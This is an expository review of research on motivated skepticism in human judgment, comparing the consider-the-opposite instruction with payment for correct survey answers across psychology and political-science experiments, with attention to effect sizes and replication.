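# Reducing motivated skepticism: the consider-the-opposite instruction and payment for correct answers

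## What motivated skepticism is and how a reduction in it is measured

Motivated skepticism is the habit of scrutinizing unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. For example, a supporter of gun control might accept a study finding that strict gun laws save lives, but question the sample if the study found that they increase deaths. Psychologists also call this disconfirmation bias. It goes together with biased assimilation, the tendency to rate a study as better or more convincing because its result agrees with one's view. Psychologists and political scientists have studied both since the late 1970s, mostly with contested policies such as capital punishment, and have tried two main ways of reducing them. One is the consider-the-opposite instruction, which tells people to ask whether they would judge the same evidence the same way if its result were reversed. The other is an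 accuracy incentive, which is anything that gives people more reason to answer correctly, usually a small payment for each right answer.

### How the bias shows up in experiments

Most of this work builds on an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and picked 48 with firm views, half in favor and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. One study compared murder rates across states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared rates within states before and after they adopted it. The researchers swapped the methods for half the students so that neither conclusion was always paired with the same method. The students then rated how well each study had been done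 and how convincing it was, on scales from −8 to 8.

Supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study that found deterrence at 1.5 on average and the other at −1.6. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, quotes written comments from two supporters on the same design, a comparison across states. One, who saw it show deterrence, praised the "carefully selected group of states." The other, who saw the opposite result, found "too many flaws in the picking of the states." Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people and found gaps at least as large. Supporters' quality ratings of the two studies differed by 3.2 points, against 3.1 in the original experiment, and opponents' by 2.8, against 1.8.

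Perhaps people would stop doing this if asked. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, ran two experiments with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. They repeatedly told participants to "set their feelings aside," rate arguments fairly and be as objective as possible. They added that participants would have to explain the controversy to other students, which should encourage an evenhanded reading. The students then rated eight arguments on gun control or affirmative action, four on each side, taken from interest groups.

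The scores followed the students' prior attitudes anyway. With both attitude and the balance of scores on a scale from 0 to 1, moving from one extreme of attitude to the other shifted the balance by 0.33 to 0.47, depending on the issue and the experiment. A computer also timed the reading, and students with strong attitudes or good political knowledge spent 25 to 50 percent longer on arguments they disagreed with. Across all students, the difference was a second or two and fell just short of statistical significance. When Taber and Lodge asked students to list their thoughts, they listed more about the arguments they disagreed with, and almost all of those thoughts were hostile. Students with weak attitudes or little knowledge mostly showed much less bias in their scores. Considerable bias remained despite the plea for fairness, but because every participant heard the plea, the experiments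 can't show whether it reduced the bias.

An argument for gun control might also really be weaker or stronger than an argument against it. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, avoided this problem by keeping the methods fixed and changing only the result. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the paper, he mailed a made-up report of a telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists (38 percent replied) and 131 skeptics of the paranormal (30 percent replied). He wrote a careful version and a sloppy one, which differed in such things as how the experimenters randomized the trials and kept sender and receiver apart, and he gave each version either a positive or a negative result. The methods in each version were identical whichever result it reported, so they can't be the reason if parapsychologists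 rate them higher when telepathy succeeds and skeptics rate them higher when it fails. Both groups favored reports that agreed with them. The skeptics did so somewhat more, though that difference was only marginally significant.

In another experiment in the same paper, which MacCoun describes, Koehler planted weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues before showing people studies on them. People still gave better ratings to studies that agreed with the planted belief, especially when the belief was strong. Kaplan (2009), in *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students' Reasoning*, notes that the gap did not come from harsh criticism of the studies that disagreed. Koehler's interpretation was that scientists assume a study was done properly when they agree with its result, and become skeptical only when they don't. If that is right, a remedy has to make people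 more critical of evidence they agree with, and making them less critical of other evidence would not be enough.

The best current evidence that the pattern is widespread comes from *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), which pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries judged the accuracy of true and false news. In 31 samples from 14 of the articles, researchers had compared headlines that suited the rater's politics with headlines that did not. Pfänder and Altay scored skepticism as the error people made on true news minus the error they made on false news, so a high score means leaning toward disbelief. Unwelcome headlines raised the score by 0.78 standard deviations (Cohen's d, 95 percent confidence interval 0.62 to 0.94). People doubted unwelcome headlines more whether the news was true or false. They told true from false about equally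 well for welcome and unwelcome headlines, so the extra doubt did not detectably help.

### When doubting an unwelcome result is reasonable

Koehler planted beliefs about issues he had invented. People are unlikely to have had much at stake in those issues, so belief alone, without any wish for it to be true, may be enough to produce unequal ratings. It is also not obviously wrong to let one's beliefs affect how one interprets a surprising result. For example, a cook whose kitchen scale reads three kilograms for an egg would conclude that the scale is faulty.

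Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the objection precise. In its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how much more probable the data are if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose one reader is 90 percent sure that the death penalty deters murder, another is only 10 percent sure, and both judge that a new study favors deterrence by 3:1. The first reader's odds rise from 9:1 to 27:1, or about 96 percent. The second reader's odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25 percent. They still disagree widely, even though neither has misjudged the study.

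Two people can also differ over the likelihood ratio without either being biased, because they trust different sources. Druckman and McGrath (2018) argue in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* that someone who distrusts climate scientists may discount their report while trying to get the answer right. That person will end up with the same belief as someone who is protecting a conclusion, so the two look alike from the outside. Taber and Lodge concede part of this about their own results, noting that an attitude based on a lot of earlier thought may deserve more trust than a new argument from a political opponent.

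Unequal scrutiny is a mistake when a reader rates the same method differently because of the result. Suppose two reports each compare murder rates in ten pairs of neighboring states, chosen by the same rule and analyzed with the same controls. One report finds fewer murders where there is a death penalty and the other finds more. A reader who believes in deterrence rates the choice of states 8 out of 10 in the report that agrees with her and 4 out of 10 in the other. She may reasonably doubt the second conclusion, and even suspect an error that nobody has spotted, but the rule for choosing states was the same in both reports and deserves the same rating. If she then cites the 4 as grounds for ignoring the report, she counts her prior belief twice, first in rating the method and again in weighing the conclusion. Lord and colleagues, whom MacCoun quotes on this, saw their students' main fault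 in a similar way. The students used the evidence to strengthen the belief that had excused their uneven reading of it.

MacCoun adds that unequal standards may also be justified when one mistake would be worse than another. If wrongly accepting a claim would be nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, a sensible person accepts it only when its probability is above 9/(9 + 1), or 90 percent. This justifies requiring stronger evidence for one conclusion than for its opposite, but not giving the same data two different weights.

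Separating wishes from prior beliefs in an experiment is harder. Colombo, Bucher and Inbar (2015), in *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science*, showed 101 people short reports supporting either morally offensive or neutral claims, which they had tried to match for believability. Participants rated the studies supporting offensive claims as less well conducted, 3.36 against 3.76 on a five-point scale. In a second experiment, a money incentive to judge the evidence accurately did not remove the bias. But the claims were only loosely matched. In a pretest, one of the three neutral claims, about breakfast and healthy weight, scored 3.85 out of 5 for credibility, while none of the offensive claims reached 2, so prior belief may explain some of the gap. An older medical experiment by Ditto and Lopez (1992), which MacCoun summarizes, gives better evidence that wishes affect judgment.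 Students who tested positive for a fictitious enzyme linked to disease examined the test more closely than those who tested negative. Ordinary prudence could explain the closer examination, but not why they also judged the disease less serious.

### Two kinds of goal and two remedies

The remedies rest on a distinction Kunda (1990) drew in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* between accuracy goals, where a person wants the right conclusion whatever it turns out to be, and directional goals, where a person wants a particular conclusion. In her account, people with directional goals search memory for facts and rules that would justify the conclusion they want, and they draw it only if they can build a case that a neutral observer might accept. They feel objective because they do not notice that the search was one-sided.

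Accuracy goals, by contrast, tend to make people think harder. Kunda reviewed experiments in which participants who expected to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. But she argued that wanting to be right helps only if people know a better way of reasoning, recognize that it is better and can recall it when they need it. Someone who wants to be fair but believes that fairness requires finding flaws in the other side's study will look for them more diligently.

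Two remedies follow from this. People who already mean to be fair, as Taber and Lodge's students may have, need a better procedure, and the 1984 consider-the-opposite experiments were an attempt to supply one. People who care more about their side than about the answer need a stronger motive, and the payment experiments offer them money. One remedy may well work where the other fails, because payment does not teach anyone how to read a study, and a good procedure is of little use to someone who does not want to apply it.

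### Ratings, beliefs and answers

Whether a remedy has worked depends on what researchers measure. The most direct measure is how people rate new evidence, as the Stanford students did. If a treatment brings a person's ratings of two identical methods closer together, it has reduced biased assimilation.

Uneven ratings of evidence are a poor guide to how far beliefs will move, because people can call a study poor and still move toward its conclusion. Lord and colleagues thought that mixed evidence had pushed their two groups further apart, but they had asked students to report their own change, and every student saw both studies. Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence for and against deterrence people received. Among participants with moderate starting views, each study that found deterrence raised belief in it by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and each study against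 it lowered belief by about the same amount. Those who read one study on each side had rated the two as unevenly as the Stanford students did. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, likewise concluded that real polarization after mixed evidence happens but is infrequent. Taber and Lodge did find polarization when they measured attitudes before and after, chiefly among students with strong views or good knowledge, so the question remains open.

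Political scientists more often measure answers to factual questions. In 1988 a national survey asked Americans whether unemployment, which had fallen from 7.1 to 5.5 percent since 1980, had gotten better or worse over that period. Over 80 percent of strong Republicans said it had gotten better, but only about 30 percent of strong Democrats did (Prior, Sood and Khanna, *You Cannot be Serious*, 2015). Researchers summarize such differences as a partisan gap, the distance between the average answers of Democrats and Republicans on a scale from 0 to 1.

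A strong Democrat who said in 1988 that unemployment had risen under Ronald Reagan may have believed it after years of discounting good news about a Republican president, which would be motivated skepticism. Or she may have had no figure in mind and sincerely reasoned on the spot that things must have gotten worse under Reagan, which is congenial inference. Or she may have known that unemployment had fallen and declined to say so, which is deliberate misreporting. Expressive responding is the broader term for any survey answer that is more partisan than the respondent's actual perception, whatever the reason.

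In the last two cases, money can change her answer without changing how she weighed the news. Prior and colleagues point out that an incentive offered with the question adds nothing to what respondents know. Kunda noted that in experiments on impressions and verdicts, motives for accuracy reduced bias only when people had them before they saw the information, and survey respondents are offered payment long after they saw the news. The experiments on instructions mostly measure ratings of evidence and change in belief, while the payment experiments mostly measure answers to factual questions. A smaller partisan gap under payment is therefore weak evidence that anyone weighs unwelcome facts more fairly.

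## Laboratory tests of the consider-the-opposite instruction, and whether training lasts

Taber and Lodge asked all their students to be fair, so they couldn't tell whether asking helps. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) had already run that comparison in *Considering the opposite*. They suspected that people misjudge evidence because they fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, an idea they traced to Francis Bacon. If so, prompting people to think of those possibilities should help more than asking them to be unbiased. They tested this on 150 participants in two experiments, one about the death penalty and one about impressions of personality.

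### The experiments of 1984

In their first experiment, Lord and colleagues repeated the 1979 death-penalty procedure with new instructions, which the psychologist Tom Stafford quotes in *How to overcome bias* (2017). They told some participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to think of themselves as a judge or juror weighing all the evidence fairly. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same high or low ratings had "exactly the same study produced results on the other side of the issue." The researchers also tried prompting people without an instruction, by giving them reading material that made the opposite possibility more obvious.

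According to Stafford, participants who heard the plea for fairness were just as biased as participants in the 1979 study. Those who followed the consider-the-opposite instruction did not rate studies that agreed with them more highly, and their views did not become more extreme. The even ratings are the more impressive result, because polarization seems to be uncommon anyway. Stafford concludes that the instruction "completely overcame" the bias. In their own summary, Lord and colleagues claimed only that both ways of prompting people to consider the opposite corrected bias more than the plea did.

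The second experiment tested how people check a guess about someone's personality. People who suspect that a stranger is an extravert tend to ask questions that fit the guess, such as what she enjoys about parties. Most people can think of something, so the answer will seem to confirm the guess even if it is wrong. Asking what she likes about an evening alone could produce evidence against it. Here too, both kinds of prompt reduced the bias more than the plea did. But participants had little reason to care whether a stranger was an extravert, so this experiment shows that the technique can correct a lapse in reasoning. Only the death-penalty experiment tested it on firmly held beliefs.

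### Why a procedure might do better than a plea

Asking people to be fair does little if they think they already are, as most people do. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) asked professional risk analysts and master's students how biased they were compared with the average person. Both groups rated themselves less biased than average, and their ratings were unrelated to how much confirmation bias they showed on the researchers' tests. Prior and colleagues' written request that survey respondents be accurate has the same limitation, because it also doesn't tell people how to do it.

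People who consider the opposite don't have to guess how much to correct for their bias. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, point out that people who adjust a judgment directly must know both the direction and the size of the bias. A reader may realize that she has probably marked down an unwelcome study without knowing whether she took off one point or four.

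Suppose a state adopts the death penalty and its murder rate falls from 8 to 6 per 100,000 people over the next two years. An opponent of the death penalty reads a study reporting this and rates its method 3 out of 10, because she thinks two years is too short and the state also hired more police during that time. She then imagines the same study with the murder rate rising from 6 to 8, and considers whether she would have made the same objections. She might admit that she would have given it a 7 and told her friends about it. Her objections may be good, but they apply equally to both versions, so she can either raise her rating of the original study or lower her rating of the imaginary one to 3.

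The exercise makes her consistent, but she can't learn from it which rating is right. A supporter of the death penalty who gave the study a 7 may gain more from the exercise than she does. If Koehler was right that people become skeptical only when they disagree with a result, the supporter hasn't yet looked for flaws, and imagining that murders had risen gives him a reason to look.

The exercise's weak point is that it relies on people being honest with themselves about a hypothetical question. Someone can wrongly believe that she would have rated the study the same way.

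Participants may also have just been giving the researchers what they wanted. Lord and colleagues described the plea for fairness as the more "demand-laden" of the two instructions, meaning that it hinted more strongly at the behavior they hoped to see. If participants had only wanted to please, the plea should have worked at least as well as the consider-the-opposite instruction. But that instruction also makes it fairly plain that a good participant would rate both studies alike. The version that used reading material is more reassuring because it did not tell anyone how to rate a study.

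### A registered test in 2023

Lilienfeld, Ammirati and Landfield, in *Giving Debiasing Away*, asked whether training the public to resist confirmation bias could temper ideological extremism. That would require techniques that still work when other researchers try them. *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) was a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews an experiment's plan before the results are known, so a disappointing result does not prevent publication. It compared a control group with groups given one of three treatments: the consider-the-opposite technique, teaching about bias, or an appeal to social norms, meaning what other people do or approve of.

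The control group showed both biased assimilation and selective exposure, which is choosing to read material that one already agrees with. None of the treatments significantly reduced biased assimilation. Social norms reduced selective exposure, but there was little evidence that considering the opposite or learning about bias did.

One likely reason for the difference from 1984 is that the original effect was smaller than it looked. Lord and colleagues divided 150 people between two experiments with at least three conditions each, so the conditions averaged at most 25 people. With two groups of 25, an ordinary statistical test has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. It would miss a difference half that size about 70 percent of the time. Small experiments that find a significant effect therefore tend to overestimate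 it, because they would usually have missed a more modest one. A modest effect would also be easier to miss in 2023, so the later result does not prove that the technique has no effect on biased assimilation.

A change of topic is a less convincing explanation. The control group showed biased assimilation, so the 2023 materials had not left people indifferent. The other two treatments also failed to reduce the bias, which suggests that it was hard to reduce in that experiment with any technique.

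Wording may matter more, because researchers use the name "consider the opposite" for two different exercises. The 1984 instruction asks people to imagine that a study had found the opposite result and consider whether they would rate it differently. In other versions, people list reasons why a belief or an estimate might be wrong. Someone could list several such reasons without noticing that she had rated a sound study too low. The reversal exercise needs a result to reverse, so it offers little help to someone still deciding which article to read. Social norms may have done better at influencing that choice because choosing an article is a simple action, and people can copy what others do without judging a study's methods.

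The 2023 result deserves more weight than the 1984 one in judging whether the technique is reliable, because the 2023 researchers committed to a plan in advance. The original instruction remains promising, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

### Anchoring, where the technique works better

The technique has worked better against anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary starting number to influence an estimate. Mussweiler and colleagues had an experimenter take a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 German car mechanics and dealers. He told some that he thought the car should sell for 2,800 marks and others that it should sell for 5,000, then asked what it was really worth. Before half of them answered, he added that a friend thought the 2,800 figure was too low or the 5,000 figure too high, and asked for arguments against the figure he had given them.

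Without that extra question, experts who had heard the high figure valued the car at 3,563 marks on average, and those who had heard the low figure at 2,520, a gap of 1,043 marks. With the question, the averages were 3,130 and 2,783, a gap of 347. Each group had only 15 experts, so these numbers are rough, but the reduction was statistically significant. In earlier research that Mussweiler and colleagues review, neither a prize for the best estimate nor a warning about the bias had reduced anchoring. Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020), in *Designing to Debias*, found that considering the opposite also reduced anchoring in a survey experiment on 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom.

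Mussweiler and colleagues then asked 31 students to estimate the chance that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election, and that Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated to run. For each question, the students first said whether the chance was above or below a supposedly random figure, either 20 or 80 percent. Some then listed three reasons why the event would happen, and others three reasons why it would not.

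Listing reasons in favor of the event raised the students' estimates and listing reasons against it lowered them, whichever figure they had seen. The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor estimates did not shrink detectably. Listing reasons therefore seems to add a second effect without removing the anchor's, which helps only if the two roughly cancel out. It can also overcorrect. Students who saw 80 percent and listed reasons against the event gave estimates 0.38 standard deviations below those of students who saw 20 percent and listed reasons in favor, though each group had only about ten answers.

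These results may not carry over to cherished beliefs. The mechanics had no attachment to the high figure of 5,000 marks, and people who know cars can easily explain why a price is too high. They had more trouble arguing against the low figure, which was close to what a dealer would pay, and found an average of only 1.33 arguments against it, compared with 2.67 against the high one. Someone arguing against a political belief she has held for years is in a similar position, because the belief seems reasonable to her and few objections come to mind. She may also have replies ready for the objections she does find.

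Asking people for more objections can increase their bias. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) studied hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one knew it would happen, by asking people to list either a few or many ways the event could have turned out differently. People who had to list many found it difficult, and their hindsight bias increased. They apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the event could hardly have gone any other way. A committed partisan who runs out of reasons why her opponents might be right could likewise conclude that they are wrong, so asking her for one or two is probably safer.

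### How long training lasts

These experiments measured people's judgments during the exercise or soon after it. The mechanics, for example, gave their estimates moments after arguing against the price. There is no sign that any of the researchers tested people again weeks later, so nobody knows how long the effect of a single instruction lasts. The evidence on lasting effects comes from studies of training, which takes longer than a single instruction and usually teaches several techniques.

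Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, offered graduate business students at HEC Paris a detective video game that took 80 to 100 minutes. Players search for a missing neighbor. After each episode, they get explanations of common biases, feedback on their own decisions and practice problems. In one type of problem, a cake turned out well when the baker used margarine, honey and brown flour in place of the usual ingredients. Players learn that to find out whether the honey was responsible, the baker should make the cake again with sugar but keep the other two substitutes. If the cake turns out just as well, the honey wasn't needed.

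The students also worked on a business case in one of their regular classes, some before playing the game and some after. Nobody told them the two were connected. The case asked whether a racing team should start a race in cold weather. The payoffs made racing attractive, but students who compared two graphs could see that the engine was almost certain to fail.

Of the 290 students who did not already know the case, 58.8 percent of those who had played the game chose to race, compared with 72.2 percent of those who had not, a relative reduction of 19 percent. Sellier and colleagues wrote 29 percent in the article, but the publisher's abstract now gives 19 percent, which matches the percentages above.

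The effect did not clearly fade. Of the students who had played 11 days earlier, 56.8 percent chose to race, compared with 63.2 percent of those who had played 43 to 52 days earlier. This difference was not significant. However, the second group had only 57 students, and its 9-point advantage over the untrained students could be due to chance (a simple calculation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about −6 to 24 points). The evidence for an effect is therefore much stronger at 11 days than at seven weeks. Earlier experiments that Sellier and colleagues cite found that players scored lower on tests of bias up to three months after the game.

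Sellier and colleagues did not preregister the experiment or assign students to the game at random. Students chose their own sessions, and those who played before the case scored somewhat higher on a short test of reflective thinking. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference and for grades. It was larger among students who played within three days before or after the case. In this group, 48.0 percent of the trained students chose to race, compared with 72.7 percent of the untrained students.

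In their written justifications, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. The training may have made them less inclined to gather arguments for an attractive option, without making them think of the opposite any more often. Alternatively, they may have decided first and written down their reasons afterwards.

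Heerma van Voss and colleagues used the same racing case to train 71 risk analysts and 118 master's students. The analysts made up more than half of those working at the national level in one European country. Participants heard a 15-minute lecture on bias, then worked through the case as a group exercise. Confirmation bias fell by about the same amount among analysts and students, though it did not disappear. The researchers tested everyone before and after the training but had no untrained group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the questions. Both tests took place in the same session as the training, so the experiment did not measure whether the improvement lasted.

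The bias in these two experiments was hardly motivated. A business student who wants to race has no long-standing belief to protect. Heerma van Voss and colleagues used problems like the one about the cake, and puzzles about which cards to turn over to test a rule. For example, to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back, one should turn over the odd numbers as well as the vowels. Some of the problems were about floods or terrorism, but these tested how people check a hypothesis, not whether people accept evidence against their own politics.

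Wider research on training gives reason for moderate hope. Tangen, Saeri and colleagues reviewed 54 randomized trials of debiasing training in education and found that it improved people's ability to avoid biases by a small average of 0.26 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). Applying the training to new kinds of problems can be harder. In *'Consider the Opposite'*, a preregistered study of training against confirmation bias, Van Brussel, Timmermans and colleagues (2020) compared different kinds of feedback and found no differences between conditions on transfer problems.

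A whole course may do more than a single session. In *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026) compared 397 undergraduates in critical thinking classes and other philosophy classes. The critical thinking classes reduced four common errors: honoring sunk costs, inferring causation from correlation, ignoring regression to the mean and overlooking opportunity costs. The improvement was more than 0.8 standard deviations and lasted at least 16 months. However, students can learn to avoid all four errors without accepting evidence they would rather reject.

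## Survey experiments that pay for correct answers

Some political scientists suspect that many partisans could give less partisan answers without training but have no reason to bother, so they have paid survey respondents for correct answers. Two teams tested this idea on Americans between 2004 and 2012. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013) also modeled how partisans choose answers, which helps explain why payment should change some people's answers and not others'.

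### How payment could change an answer

The model concerns congenial answers, meaning those that make the respondent's own party look good or the other party look bad. Bullock and colleagues assume that people get some satisfaction from honesty, some from money and some from supporting their party. The value of an answer to a respondent is

value = (1 + I)p + c·e

Here p is the respondent's estimate of the probability that the answer is correct, I is the payment for a correct answer, and c is the respondent's taste for supporting the party. The term e is 1 for the congenial answer and 0 for any other. Values are measured in units where giving an answer the respondent is certain of is worth 1 even without payment.

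Suppose a question has two possible answers. If the congenial one has a chance p of being correct, it is worth (1 + I)p + c, and the other is worth (1 + I)(1 − p). The respondent gives the congenial answer when

c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p)

Suppose a Democrat in 1988 has to say whether unemployment rose or fell under Reagan. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it rose, and her taste for supporting her party is 0.6. Without payment, "rose" is worth 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 to her and "fell" is worth 0.7, so she says that it rose. If a correct answer also earns a payment of I = 1, "rose" is worth 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and "fell" is worth 1.4, so she says that it fell. The payment raises the threshold above which her taste for supporting her party would lead her to answer "rose" from 0.4 to 0.8.

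If she thinks the two answers are equally likely to be correct, the threshold is zero at any level of payment. Neither answer gives her a better chance of the money, so she may as well support her party. A partisan gap can therefore survive payment even if Democrats and Republicans have the same beliefs, because they may all be unsure. It can also survive because some people value supporting their party more than the money, or because the two sides believe different things.

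To find out how much of the gap comes from people who are unsure, Bullock and colleagues proposed paying for "don't know" as well. In the model, that answer is worth V + D, where V is the satisfaction of admitting ignorance and D is the payment for doing so. It beats the uncongenial answer when (1 + I)(1 − p) is less than V + D. It beats the congenial answer when

c < V + D − (1 + I)p

(The working paper prints a ratio in place of this difference, but the ratio does not follow from the formula for the value of an answer.)

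With I = 1, V = 0.5 and D = 0.75, "don't know" is worth 1.25. A Democrat who thinks the two answers equally likely, and whose taste for supporting her party is 0.2, gets 1.2 from the congenial answer and 1.0 from the other, so she says "don't know." Without the extra payment, "don't know" would be worth only 0.5 and she would give the congenial answer. The Democrat who put the chance at 30 percent still says "fell," which is worth 1.4 to her. Paying for "don't know" therefore changes the answers of people whom payment for correct answers can't influence.

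### The experiments by Bullock and colleagues

In October 2008, Bullock and colleagues asked people in a national internet survey ten questions with some partisan relevance, such as whether inflation had risen since George W. Bush took office. They analyzed the answers of 419 people who called themselves Democrats or Republicans. About half, chosen at random, learned that each correct answer would enter them in a drawing for a $200 Amazon gift certificate. The researchers estimated that this made each correct answer worth about 17 cents.

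On a scale from 0 to 1, the average partisan gap was 0.118 without the lottery and 0.053 with it, a reduction of 55 percent. The gap shrank on all eight questions in this analysis, though the change was statistically significant by itself on only one of them.

They left out two questions on which the unpaid Democrats and Republicans had shown no clear gap. For example, 88 percent of Democrats and 90 percent of Republicans correctly said that the budget deficit had grown under Bush. Leaving these questions out is reasonable, because payment can't reduce a gap that doesn't exist, but doing so makes partisans look more divided than they were. Across all ten questions, the average gap in the unpaid group was about 0.096. Leaving the two questions out probably also exaggerates the effect of the lottery, because some of the remaining eight may have shown a large gap in the unpaid group by chance.

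In the 2012 experiment, Bullock and colleagues recruited people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analyzed the answers of 795 partisans. Participants answered by dragging a pointer along a scale, and an answer counted as correct if a bar under the pointer covered the right figure. Everyone answered five questions before hearing about any bonus, then answered a set of seven that included the same five. For these seven, a control group received a flat 50 cents. Another group earned between $0.10 and $1.00 for each correct answer. A third group had the same offer and could also earn 20, 25 or 33 percent of the amount for a correct answer by choosing "don't know."

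The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers was 0.145 in the control group, 0.058 among people paid for correct answers and 0.028 among those also paid for answering "don't know". On a question about how much unemployment had changed under Bush, these gaps would equal differences of about 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points.

People chose "don't know" for 48 percent of their answers when Bullock and colleagues paid them for it, compared with 15 percent in a further group offered the same option without payment. Many people seem to have known almost nothing about the questions. At the lowest rate, "don't know" earned a fifth as much as a correct answer, while a blind guess had at most about a one-in-six chance of being right. Anyone who could rule out even a fifth of the scale would have earned slightly more on average by guessing, yet people still chose "don't know" 46 percent of the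 time. Some of them, though, may have preferred a certain payment to a gamble.

Bullock and colleagues gave every "don't know" the same position on the scale, whichever party the respondent supported, so these answers automatically narrowed the gap between the parties. If 48 percent of answers in each party move to that position and the rest stay as they were, a gap of 0.058 falls to about 0.030, close to the observed 0.028. The fall therefore does not mean that the people who kept answering agreed more. People gave up many partisan answers for a few cents because they were only guessing.

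The 60 percent reduction from paying for correct answers is also less certain than it looks, because the control group included only 89 partisans. That group's gap was 0.145, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.20. On the same ten questions, the average gap before anyone heard about a bonus was only about 0.087. If that is closer to the normal gap, payment closed about a third of it. Bullock and colleagues avoided comparing answers before and after the treatment because answering a question twice may itself change the answer, but their control group may well have been unusually divided by chance.

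The gap did not shrink steadily as payments rose. The estimated reduction was 56 percent for $0.10, 42 percent for $0.75 and 80 percent for $1.00. The separate estimated reductions from paying $1.00 per correct answer and $0.33 per "don't know" add up to the whole gap, but both estimates are imprecise.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) published these experiments in a journal article with the same title. The sample sizes and gaps quoted from it in Malka and Adelman's *Expressive Survey Responding* match those in the working paper, as do the rounded gaps in Bullock and Lenz's (2019) review, *Partisan Bias in Surveys*. The article also includes a smaller replication from late 2012, in which 593 partisans in a national survey answered one question about unemployment under Barack Obama. According to Malka and Adelman, the gap was 0.366 without payment. Paying for correct answers reduced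 it by 0.132, or 36 percent, and paying for both correct answers and "don't know" reduced it by 0.222. Only 9 percent of people said "don't know" this time, so those answers can't account for much of the additional reduction. The replication is limited evidence, though, because it used only one question and the effect of paying for correct answers alone was only marginally significant.

Payment in the main 2012 experiment also did not make people's answers more accurate. The average distance between an answer and the truth was 0.28 on the 0-to-1 scale, with or without payment. Payment moved Democrats' and Republicans' answers closer to each other but no closer to the truth, as one might expect if many of them were guessing. If most of them had been hiding the correct answer, payment should have led them to give it.

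### Payment compared with a free appeal

Prior and colleagues ran two experiments in national surveys, one shortly before the 2004 election and one in spring 2008. Each had five questions about the economy, on subjects such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of Americans without health insurance. The researchers paid some respondents $1 per correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. In 2008, another, unpaid group received an accuracy appeal, a written request to answer as accurately as possible. These respondents were told that the questions had right and wrong answers and, in red type, how important accuracy was to the researchers.

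Prior and colleagues counted congenial and uncongenial errors separately. Unemployment in August 2004 was around 5 percent. A Republican who chose 3 percent made a congenial error, because the low figure flattered a Republican president, while a Democrat who chose the same answer made an uncongenial one. For questions without a fixed list of answers, the researchers counted any answer within a set range as correct. They chose ranges that made about a third of the answers correct, and other ranges gave similar results.

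Their measure of bias was the percentage of congenial errors minus the percentage of uncongenial errors. Across both surveys, this was 11.5 points without payment and 6.1 points with it. Correct answers rose from 32.3 to 36.5 percent, so here payment did improve accuracy. In 2008, the appeal reduced bias about as much as $2 per answer did:

| 2008 survey | Congenial errors | Correct answers | Uncongenial errors | Bias |
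|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 points |
| Payment | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy appeal | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 points |

The appeal hardly changed the number of correct answers, because it reduced errors that favored the respondent's own party and increased errors that went against it by about the same amount. Prior and colleagues suggest that some people overcorrect when they try to be accurate. For example, a Democrat who suspects that her first guess is too hard on a Republican president may adjust it too far in his favor.

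An accuracy appeal costs almost nothing, so it would be very useful to survey researchers if it worked reliably. But Bullock and colleagues also tried one in their 2008 survey and found no effect on the partisan gap. Bullock and Lenz describe the evidence on such appeals as mixed.

Prior and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which detect a change only in the predicted direction and so make it easier to reach significance. This choice is defensible because they had predicted that payment and the appeal would reduce bias. Judging by the standard errors, the effect of payment across both surveys would still be significant at the 5 percent level in a two-tailed test. In 2008 alone, neither the effect of payment nor that of the appeal would be significant in a two-tailed test.

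Prior and colleagues report that payment made answers less congenial on eight of the ten questions. On the other two, both about the estate tax, payment made answers slightly more congenial, but neither increase was significant. The researchers had expected Republicans to exaggerate the number of people who pay this tax and Democrats to understate it.

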